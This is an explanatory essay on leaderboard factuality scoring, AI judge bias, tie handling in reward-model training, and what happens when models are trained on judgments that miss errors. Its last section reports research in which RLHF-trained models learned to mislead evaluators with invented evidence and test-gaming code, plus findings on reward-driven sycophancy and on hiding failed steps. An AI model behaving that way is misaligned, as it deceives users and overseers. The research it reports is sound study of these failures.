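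Arena reports that the system had labelled more than two million claims, including over 1.3 million from about 130,000 battles in Text Arena. About 87 percent of the Text Arena claims were true, compared with 89 percent in Search Arena, where models can look things up. Text Arena answers contained five claims on average. If every claim were equally likely to be false, independently of the others, an answer with five claims would be entirely correct only about half the time. False claims probably cluster in certain answers, and Arena calls its checking very pedantic, but real voters evidently have many more errors to notice than the voters in the example above.

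Arena fits one set of ratings to the votes and the factuality results together, with a default weight of 25 percent on factuality. Arena says that at this weight, a model can't reach the top if it is careless with facts or if it avoids errors by saying nothing useful. When only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle counts as a tie if those claims are mostly true, and that answer loses if they are mostly false. Arena leaves a battle out of the factuality results if neither answer makes a checkable claim.

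Factuality and preference have only a weak positive correlation, and Arena describes the two signals as "largely orthogonal". As the weight on factuality rises, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models gain points or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models lose points or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop heavily. Most of the models that voters like best lose points, as they would with almost any weakly related second measure, because a model at the top of one list will usually be closer to the middle of the other.

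The weak correlation could mean that voters overlook errors. It could also mean that they notice an error, such as a wrong date, but don't care because the rest of the answer is useful. The measure is also limited because it averages over claims. A trivial error counts as much as a dangerous one, and an answer with five true claims out of five scores higher than one with 18 out of 20. Arena could separate overlooked errors from forgiven ones by showing a random half of voters the fact-check before they vote. If their votes differed from those of the other half, the other half must have been missing errors.

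For this ranking, Arena uses a curve to convert differences in accuracy into wins. It set the curve's steepness so that the factuality results vary as much as the human votes. A steeper curve would have spread the models further apart without any change in their accuracy. So although the ranking can show which of two models makes fewer false claims, a 50-point lead in factuality isn't comparable to a 50-point lead in votes.

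### When the judge is a model

Arena's fact-checkers are AI systems, and AI judges can saturate much as human voters do. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to score eight models' summaries of 445 contracts on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' average scores for avoiding made-up content all rounded to 1.00, with only 0.00225 between the best and worst. The gap was 0.025 for understandability and 0.182 for completeness.

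They then changed the task so that a model first listed the facts, questions and details in each contract and marked the main points, and the judge checked each summary against the list. The new scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.48. GPT-4.1-mini preserved 46 percent of the listed details about people, organisations and other entities, while GPT-4o preserved 14 percent. So the overall scores had hidden large differences in what the summaries contained.

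A wider spread doesn't by itself make a measure better, since random numbers would also spread the models out. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet compared their scores with what readers prefer. It's also possible that all eight models really did avoid making things up. A more worrying problem is that when models had to summarise several documents in 100 words, the judge treated omitted details as inventions, which lowered the scores for avoiding made-up content by about five points out of ten.

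Comparing answers side by side may make errors harder for a model to spot. In *ReFACT* (2025), by Wang, Preiß and colleagues, GPT-4o looked for scientific errors in answers based on a Reddit forum. Its F1 score, which combines how many errors a judge finds with how often the errors it flags are real, was 0.67 for single answers and 0.53 for pairs. Models newer than GPT-4o may not share this weakness. Model judges are also biased toward their own answers. Arena (2026) reported in September that they choose these answers 70 percent more often than people do.

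Evaluators can correct such biases with a small set of reliable labels. They let the judge score a large number of answers, have experts score a random sample of the same kind, and use the sample to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much expert work this saves. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the expert's verdict and the judge's verdict on the same answer. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, $n$ expert verdicts are worth as much as

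$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

expert verdicts alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. The judge can therefore at best double the value of the expert labels.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model and the judge are each right with probability $b$, independently of each other. The formula then simplifies to $n\,(1 + (2b-1)^2)$. For model B in the example, which is right 94 percent of the time, 1,000 expert verdicts plus any number of verdicts from an equally good judge are worth about 1,770 expert verdicts. The factor approaches 2 only as both the model and the judge become perfect. In tests on two real benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above a factor of two, and then only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

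Without expert labels, a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X answers 85 correctly, including those 80, and model Y answers 90 correctly, including the same 80. Marked against the judge's answers, X scores 95 and Y scores 90, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

Dorner and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts. They also show that if a judge agrees with experts on 85 percent of answers, its estimate of a model's score can still be off by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, and the error can differ from model to model. To guarantee the right order for two models that are 2 points apart, the judge would have to agree with experts on more than 99 percent of answers for both models.

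The limit applies only when the judge is no better than the model it judges. A fact-checker with a search engine and plenty of time may well be more accurate than the model that wrote the answer, even if both run on the same underlying system. Arena seems to be relying on this.

Later work has looked for better corrections. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the subtraction method with another approach that uses the judge's error rates. If a judge notices a share $h$ of real errors and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of correct answers, then

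$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{reported error rate} - f}{h - f}.$$

If the voters in the earlier example marked each answer as sound or faulty, with $h$ at 25 percent and $f$ at 2 percent, they would report errors in 2.46 percent of A's answers and 3.38 percent of B's. The formula recovers the true error rates of 2 and 6 percent from these figures. But if the false alarm rate on A's answers were actually 3 percent and the analyst assumed 2, the formula would put A's error rate at 6.3 percent, slightly worse than B's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output, which should reduce this problem. Analysts still need reliable labels to learn those rates, and votes alone don't supply them.

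### Preference as the target

All of this assumes that voters ought to notice errors. One can reply that a leaderboard should measure what users prefer, because a chatbot exists to serve them. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) compares an answer full of helpful information that is 90 percent true with one that says very little but is 100 percent true. Most people would want the first unless the stakes were extremely high. Arena also defends style as a legitimate part of quality, since a chat system has to communicate well.

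Some differences that people miss do not deserve their attention. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used an automatic measure of speech rhythm to select Chinese texts that should have sounded more natural. The selected texts scored better on the measure, but human raters chose them in only 8 of 16 blind comparisons and a model judge in 9 of 16. Sixteen comparisons are too few to detect anything but a very strong preference. Still, the model judge could tell human writing from a model's more than 90 percent of the time, and Qian concluded that the measure was at fault.

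The reply works well for tone, layout and length, which readers can judge fully by reading the answer, but badly for facts. Someone who votes for an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine believes the dose is right, and would vote differently if they knew it was wrong. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that preference votes reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain correctness, honesty and safety. If the target is what users would choose after checking, votes from people who haven't checked measure it imperfectly, and developers who train on those votes inherit the imperfection.

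Measures that don't depend on voters still separate leading models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 157.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April, scores 149.7. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, 5 points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it within days. Claude Opus 4.6 is an earlier model, so it must be at least 5 points behind Fable 5.2 on the index, although the two are level on Arena.

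## How reward models treat ties and near-ties, 2022 to 2026

Developers train chat models on scores from reward models, so a gap between two of those scores, unlike a rating gap on a leaderboard, can change the chat models themselves.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the usual basis for the scores. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_w$ and $y_l$ be the chosen and rejected answers. The loss for one comparison is

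$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Minimising the total is the same maximum likelihood fit that leaderboards use, except that a neural network scores every answer, where a leaderboard gives each model a single number.

This loss requires a winner in each pair, so developers may drop ties from the training data. Meta discarded pairs with similar responses when it trained Llama 3 in 2024, according to its report, as quoted in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

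Developers can make annotators choose a winner. In HH-RLHF, a set of more than 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, every pair has one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks for help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running they like, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The annotator preferred the first, but across ten reward models that another group trained on the data, the average difference between the two answers' scores was only 0.003.

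The third option is to keep the tie and give it a label of one half. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero. This is the half-win rule again, applied to answers instead of models.

### How much half labels shrink a reward

If annotators split like the voters in the earlier example, with 45 for the better answer, 30 for the worse one and 25 ties, half labels give a fitted difference of 0.30. The decisive votes alone would give 0.41. (A reward model seldom sees the same pair twice, so in practice it averages over pairs that look similar to it.)

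Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out the same effect for forced choices. They assumed that annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model and that those who would have called a tie pick an answer at random, which has the same effect on average as a half label. If $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\theta$ the tie parameter, the fitted difference is

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

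The added term always pulls the difference towards zero. With 35 percent ties, small differences shrink by 12 percent, as small rating gaps do under the half-win rule. Large differences shrink by at most 0.25, or about 43 Elo points, so the proportional loss is greatest when the answers are close.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that the average label equals the share of people who would prefer the first answer, so half labels don't shrink anything. If 80 percent would prefer it, for example, then 60 percent might choose it and 40 percent might call a tie, labeled 0.5, which gives an average of 0.8.

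The two papers disagree less than they seem to. If everyone who calls a tie would guess when forced to choose, half labels give exactly the same result as a forced choice, as Liu, Pan and colleagues assume. Liu, Ge and Zhu find shrinkage in the same numbers because they compare them with the strengths in Rao and Kupper's formula. Half labels show a smaller gap than a forced choice only if people who call ties still lean towards the better answer.

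### When the size of a reward matters

A developer who uses a reward model only to pick the best of several answers needs the right order and nothing else. Training is different. The chat model usually earns the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, and a weight called $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the best possible result of training, then for any two answers to a prompt

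$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Only the reward divided by $\beta$ matters. If ties shrink every reward difference by a third, a developer can reduce $\beta$ by a third and get the same model. Developers already tune $\beta$ by trial, so they might correct for this kind of shrinkage without noticing it.

Shrinkage that differs between topics is harder to fix. Suppose annotators tie on 10 percent of pairs of equally good coding answers and on 50 percent of pairs of equally good stories. In both topics, the true difference between two answers is 1, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. The table uses Davidson's model for ties.

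| Reward differences | $\beta$ | Model writes the better code | Model writes the better story |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
| From half labels | 0.5 | 86% | 73% |
| From half labels | 0.45 | 88% | 75% |
| From half labels | 0.25 | 97% | 88% |

No single value of $\beta$ corrects both topics, because lowering it enough to correct the stories pushes the coding answers much further than the developer intended. At the original $\beta$, stories account for only 28 percent of the model's total movement away from its starting point, as measured by the penalty, when they should account for half. The effect is milder under Rao and Kupper's model, with the better story at 82 percent instead of 73.

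Dropping ties also moves training away from stories, because it removes more story comparisons than coding comparisons. If the data start with equal numbers of each, and 10 percent of the coding comparisons and 50 percent of the story comparisons are ties, stories make up only 36 percent of what remains.

This may be what the developer wants. If readers call a tie because they would be happy with either story, the effort is better spent on code. But if they have a mild preference and are reluctant to state it, the chat model will improve less at stories than readers would like.

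### Margins and weights

Many datasets record how strongly an annotator prefers an answer, which gives developers a way to treat near-ties differently from clear wins. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used a margin. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the loss became

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m),$$

and Meta tried margins $m$ of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for answers that annotators called significantly better, better, slightly better and negligibly better. A significantly better answer has to be 3 points ahead before its loss falls to the level that a negligibly better one has at zero. If both are 1 point ahead, the push to widen the difference is about three times as strong for the significantly better answer.

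Other developers multiply the loss by a weight. The dataset HelpSteer2 came with weights of 3, 2 and 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 10, 3 and 1, so a comparison between a good and a bad answer counts ten times as much as one between two good answers. A third approach extends the half label, so that a strong preference might count as 0.95 and a faint one as 0.65. A label of 0.95 sets a target difference of about 2.9 points between the two answers' scores, and a label of 0.65 sets one of about 0.6.

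Developers choose all these numbers by intuition. Afsharrad and colleagues object that the numbers aren't based on any model of how annotators behave, and that developers have to choose them again whenever the answer sheet changes. Margins and weights also worsen the uneven treatment of topics, because a topic on which people seldom feel strongly gets small margins and low weights throughout.

### A tie as its own outcome

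Liu, Ge and Zhu proposed fitting the reward model with Rao and Kupper's formula, which gives a tie its own probability. They had no large dataset with human-labelled ties, so they used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to label ties in HH-RLHF. Llama found 847 and Qwen 3,553, at most about 2 percent of the data. The tie-aware method did better against the ordinary one as the share of ties in the training data rose. That is encouraging, but the evaluation relied on the same two models, with one labelling the ties and the other judging the results.

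They also tried to correct for shrinkage in data without ties. On a very small model, the correction raised the share of test pairs ranked correctly from 53 to 60 percent. Stretching reward differences can't by itself change which answer ranks first, so the gain probably came from a side effect on training. With a larger model, the corrected version won 56 percent of decisive comparisons with Llama as the judge and 54 percent with Qwen.

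Chen, Yang and colleagues put both Rao and Kupper's and Davidson's formulas into direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method, from 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model on the comparisons directly. It treats

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

as the reward of an answer, so an answer's reward rises when the model becomes more likely to write it. For a true tie, the ideal model keeps the two answers in the same proportion as before training.

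"On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties" (2024) tests tie-aware versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), mainly on translation. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the translations worse. The tie-aware versions used the same pairs and matched the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model.

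The reward differences on new pairs show what the ties taught. These figures are for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Training | Average difference, clear pairs | Spread of differences, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, with ties | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao and Kupper, with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Without ties in its training data, the model had strong preferences between translations of almost equal quality. Adding ties shrank the reward differences under every method. Ordinary DPO shrank them fairly uniformly, so clear pairs were no easier to distinguish from tied ones. Under the two tie models, the average difference on clear pairs rose from about 0.6 to more than 2 times the spread on tied pairs, an increase that changing $\beta$ could not have produced.

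Dropping ties mainly changes a leaderboard's scale, but in reward model training it also removes all the examples from which the model could learn which differences between answers don't matter. The model may then score those differences arbitrarily.

### Human ties in video

The automatic measure in the translation experiment always scored one translation at least slightly higher, so its ties were not quite like human ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used ties from professional annotators, who compared 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt and could call a tie on each criterion. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model gave the two videos in many tied pairs quite different scores. A model using Rao and Kupper's formula gave the videos in most tied pairs nearly equal scores, while keeping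 large score differences for clear wins.

They fixed the tie parameter at 5, which implies that two equally good videos tie two times in three. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same formula and value. The value was fixed in advance and happened to work, but it may not match how often annotators call ties.

*SoliReward* (2025) creates ties by pairing good videos with other good videos. It argues that training only on wins and losses rewards ever larger differences in score, which leaves isolated peaks. A video model trained on those scores then learns to reach the peaks with videos that score well for the wrong reasons. Adding ties kept the scores of good videos closer together.

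*IsoVRBench* (2026) tests nine video reward models, some of which often give both videos in a pair the same score. One of them, VisionReward, has no preference on 21 percent of pairs. It ranks second, with 71 percent accuracy, if those pairs are left out, and seventh if they count as wrong. If they counted as half right, it would have about 67 percent accuracy and rank sixth. Ties are usually left out, which raises the measured accuracy of a model that gives tied scores on hard pairs.

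### Learned thresholds and noisier prompts

Afsharrad and colleagues extended the threshold idea to seven grades, from significantly worse through about equal to significantly better. Each grade covers a range of reward differences, and the training data determine its boundaries. If annotators become more reluctant to name a winner, the middle range can widen while the rewards stay the same. In one test, the researchers shifted labels by one grade, and accuracy hardly changed even when they shifted every label.

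The experiments trained three base models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. The main version of the new method had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations, so margins, weights or soft labels often did as well or better. On 448 test pairs, the new method predicted the exact grade 30 percent of the time and came within one grade 73 percent of the time. The best of the older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16 and 49 percent.

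Its mistakes were also smaller. When it ranked the wrong answer first, the average difference in reward was 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary reward model. Some of that improvement may come from scale, because the method penalises large thresholds and so probably keeps all the rewards smaller. Dividing an ordinary model's rewards by eight would shrink the average difference about as much without making the model more accurate. The number of mistakes doesn't depend on scale, and it fell from 433 to 282.

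A single set of thresholds for all prompts still can't correct for topics where people tie more often. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, address the uneven case by giving each prompt its own noise level $q$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{q}\right).$$

This brings back Thurstone's problem, because a prompt with small differences looks the same as one with noisy judges. Most prompts in the data have only one comparison, so $q$ can't be estimated separately for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict $q$ from the prompt, using the recorded strength of preference as a second source of information.

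A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with Khorasani and colleagues' best method, won 65.3 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. With $q$ held constant it won 56.6 percent, so varying the noise level by prompt seems to help. However, the judge was another reward model, which may share biases with the methods it was judging. The version with varying $q$ also did better when GPT-4.1 judged a different set of prompts, but by a smaller margin. The researchers caution that their network may be picking up errors in its own training signal as well as disagreement among annotators.

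Developers can also compare more than two answers at a time. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, rank several answers to a prompt in layers. Comparisons within a layer add nothing to the loss, but the reward model is still trained to score each tied answer above those in lower layers and below those in higher ones. This keeps tied answers in the training data without treating them as exactly equal.

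### Where no answer is objectively right

Creative writing is a natural place to look for near-ties. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, covering genres from poetry to advertising. They removed texts with factual errors, bad grammar or obvious departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect.

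Fourteen language models acting as judges agreed with the annotators 53.9 percent of the time on average, and seven reward models averaged 58.2 percent. Four of the seven output a score directly, as reward models usually do, and averaged 52.7 percent. (Two of these four, from different developers, have the same English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.) The other three write out their reasoning first. One of them reached 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese, but the other two scored between 50 and 63 percent.

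These pairs weren't near-ties for the annotators, because Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores were at least one point apart. Most models either missed the difference that the annotators saw or judged it differently.

Individual results suggest that some models could tell the texts apart, although Ying and colleagues call the averages indistinguishable from chance. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro agreed with the annotators on 69 percent of the English pairs. OpenAI's o3 agreed on only 42 percent of the Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below an even split, so its choices must have depended on some difference between the texts, and it tended to choose the ones the annotators liked less. Opposite preferences cancel out in the average, as they did with the two pork tasters in 1952.

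Ying and colleagues also report scores that vary widely between genres, with one reward model scoring 18 percent on Chinese poetry. Many of these differences are probably due to chance. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests there were only eleven pairs.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The labels also reflect the annotators' taste, and a new panel would probably reverse some of them.

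### Calibration or noise

A reward model is calibrated if the differences between its scores correctly predict how often people agree with it. A difference of 1 should mean that 73 percent of people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

If a reward model picks the better of two stories only 54 percent of the time, a calibrated difference between their rewards would be 0.16. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the chat model would then write the favoured story 58 percent of the time. If the reward model had been trained only on clear pairs and gave a difference of 2, the chat model would write the favoured story 98 percent of the time, and that story would be the worse one in 46 percent of cases. Some of the uneven shrinkage described earlier is therefore protective, because reward differences should be small where the reward model is unreliable, even if that slows progress on those topics.

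Liu, Pan and colleagues tested directly whether ties help calibration. They treated a large reward model as the source of truth and trained two small ones on its labels. In one experiment, the small models were trained on either forced choices, drawn at random according to the large model's probabilities, or labels that could also be one half, meaning a tie. Allowing ties raised accuracy on a separate benchmark from 76.7 to 80.2 percent for one model and from 82.4 to 85.8 percent for the other. A forced choice between two nearly equal answers is close to a coin flip, and the tie label removes that randomness.

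The other experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Cross-entropy measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and lower is better.

| Share of ties | Cross-entropy, Llama 3.2 1B | Benchmark accuracy | Cross-entropy, Gemma 2 2B | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
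| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 77.5% | 0.61 | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

Making ties a quarter of the training pairs was enough to correct most of the overconfidence, and it barely changed how often the models put two answers in the right order. Accuracy held up even when 75 percent of the pairs were ties and only about 8,000 decisive pairs were left. When every pair was a tie, both models learned to score all answers alike.

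Near-ties therefore add noise mainly when annotators must pick a winner. Recording them with a half label or a separate tie outcome helps calibrate the reward model, at least when the labels are sound. Liu, Pan and colleagues prefer half labels because a tie model needs an extra parameter and a reward model doesn't have to predict ties. Their argument is reasonable for a single topic with a steady tie rate. A separate tie outcome is more useful when some annotators call ties more readily than others, because with half labels their caution results in smaller rewards.

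Most of this evidence comes from ties that a program assigned, but people call ties for other reasons. If annotators call a tie because they missed an error in one answer, both methods will produce a well-calibrated reward model that gives the error no weight.

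## What happens when models are trained on judgments that miss errors, 2024 to 2026

If voters overlook a false date, a leaderboard may show two systems closer together than they are. Training a model on the same votes changes the model itself, because training raises the probability of answers that score well. Answers that judges overrate can then become common, even if the model seldom wrote them before.

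When judges fail to notice that one answer is better than another, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't make the better one more common. The model therefore keeps making errors that judges miss. Such an error may even become more common if avoiding it takes something judges dislike, such as a long caveat. The worst case is an error that makes an answer more convincing. An invented statistic can sound better than an admission that nobody knows the figure, and judges who don't look it up will then reward the invention.

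### A convincing error

Suppose a model can give either a careful correct answer or a confident wrong one, and initially gives the wrong one 20 percent of the time. A quarter of judges notice the error and vote for the correct answer. The rest think both answers are correct, and 70 percent of them prefer the confident one. The wrong answer therefore wins 0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5 percent of the votes, a lead of only 17 Elo points.

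A reward model that fits these votes scores the wrong answer higher by $\log(0.525/0.475) = 0.10$. By the formula for the best result of penalised training, with a penalty weight of $\beta$, the odds of a wrong answer become

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.10}{\beta}\right).$$

The table shows how often the trained model gives the wrong answer. The last two columns change the judges or the ballot.

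| Penalty weight $\beta$ | 25% notice the error | 25% notice it, and a third of the others call a tie | 35% notice the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 17% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

In this case, training removes the error if more than 29 percent of judges notice it and spreads it if fewer do. Just above or below 29 percent, the votes are close to even, so a leaderboard would show a small gap whether training removes the error or spreads it.

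A tie button helps here, as it does on a leaderboard. In this example, it reverses the direction of training once more than a sixth of the people who missed the error use it. The calculation counts each tie as half a win and assumes that the people who still choose an answer keep their 70 percent preference for the confident one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general version for many possible answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Under light training, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under heavy training, the highest rewards count for more than the average, so a few very highly rated agreeing answers can increase sycophancy even if corrections have the higher average reward. The effect nearly disappears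 if the starting model almost always corrects the user.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of draws increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

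They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception in it. Arena collects its votes this way. Nobody has tested the conjecture, but a simple test would be to have other people judge the same answers.

In a small experiment, Qian traced a judge's bias into a model trained on its verdicts. A language model judged pairs of short Chinese essays twice and, when its two verdicts agreed, preferred the shorter essay 68 percent of the time. Qian then used 240 such pairs to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, but the typical output shrank from 237 characters to 75 after training. Adding a term that rewarded the model for reproducing the preferred essays restored part of the length. Qian caught the problem before any human evaluation because length is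 easy to measure, whereas an increase in convincing false statements would have been harder to catch.

### Teaching a model to persuade

In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

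For the reading task, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

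Researchers trained the reading model against one of two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to approximate the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
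|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. It fell by 1.8 points with the reward based on Arena votes, according to figures in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). In the first setting, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

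The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators weren't simply facing harder questions. The wrong outputs had become harder to recognise. The reading model supported its wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Training the models had lowered the evaluators' sensitivity, which leaderboards usually treat as a fixed property of their voters.

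Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and in the replication it learned to give the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time and argue for it.

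They repeated the experiment with the Arena-based reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore explains most of the improvement, while the newer model or the added reasoning probably explains why accuracy stopped falling.

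Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problems cut short. The researchers accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice.

I think their objection is right about ordinary training, where a developer would normally show the reward model the passage. But the faulty setup is a fair test of what happens when a reward can't measure correctness. Without the passage, a reward model can only score how an argument sounds, like a voter who lacks the knowledge to check it. In the original paper, when Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

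A theorem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) covers judges who see only part of what a system did. If the behaviour their feedback rates highest is not truly the best, the system must make people overestimate its work, sacrifice real performance to stop them from underestimating it, or both. Hiding a failed step is an example of the first, and spending time on reassuring progress reports is an example of the second. The theorem does not quantify either effect.

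*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues note that the known cases of such behaviour in products came from optimising for feedback from users rather than from paid annotators. Arena's voters are more like those users than like paid annotators, since they judge answers to their own questions and nobody pays them to check.

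### Arena's AutoEval

On 30 July 2026 Arena began publishing ratings for new models before people had voted on them. Its AutoEval system scores answers with a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. To rate a new model, AutoEval samples a real prompt that another model has already answered, has the new model answer it and scores both answers. It turns the difference between the scores into a fractional vote, such as 0.6 for one side. Arena combines these votes with human votes on the other models and fits its usual ratings. The process takes less than an hour, and Arena updates the new model's rating once enough people have voted.

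Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained on votes up to the end of that month. AutoEval's ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, it picked the same winner as the voters over 90 percent of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. Those results justify using it to drop weak candidates. They are weaker evidence for its ordering of the top models, because only one pair of neighbours in the top ten was more than 10 points apart in mid-November.

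Comparing AutoEval's predictions with live votes can correct the scale of the ratings. If AutoEval gives a preference a probability of 0.8 when only 60 percent of people would agree, it puts the models' ratings too far apart. The comparison can also catch biases that voters don't share, such as overrating long answers. Arena also says that the reward model has to handle ties explicitly and keep up with changes in what users want.

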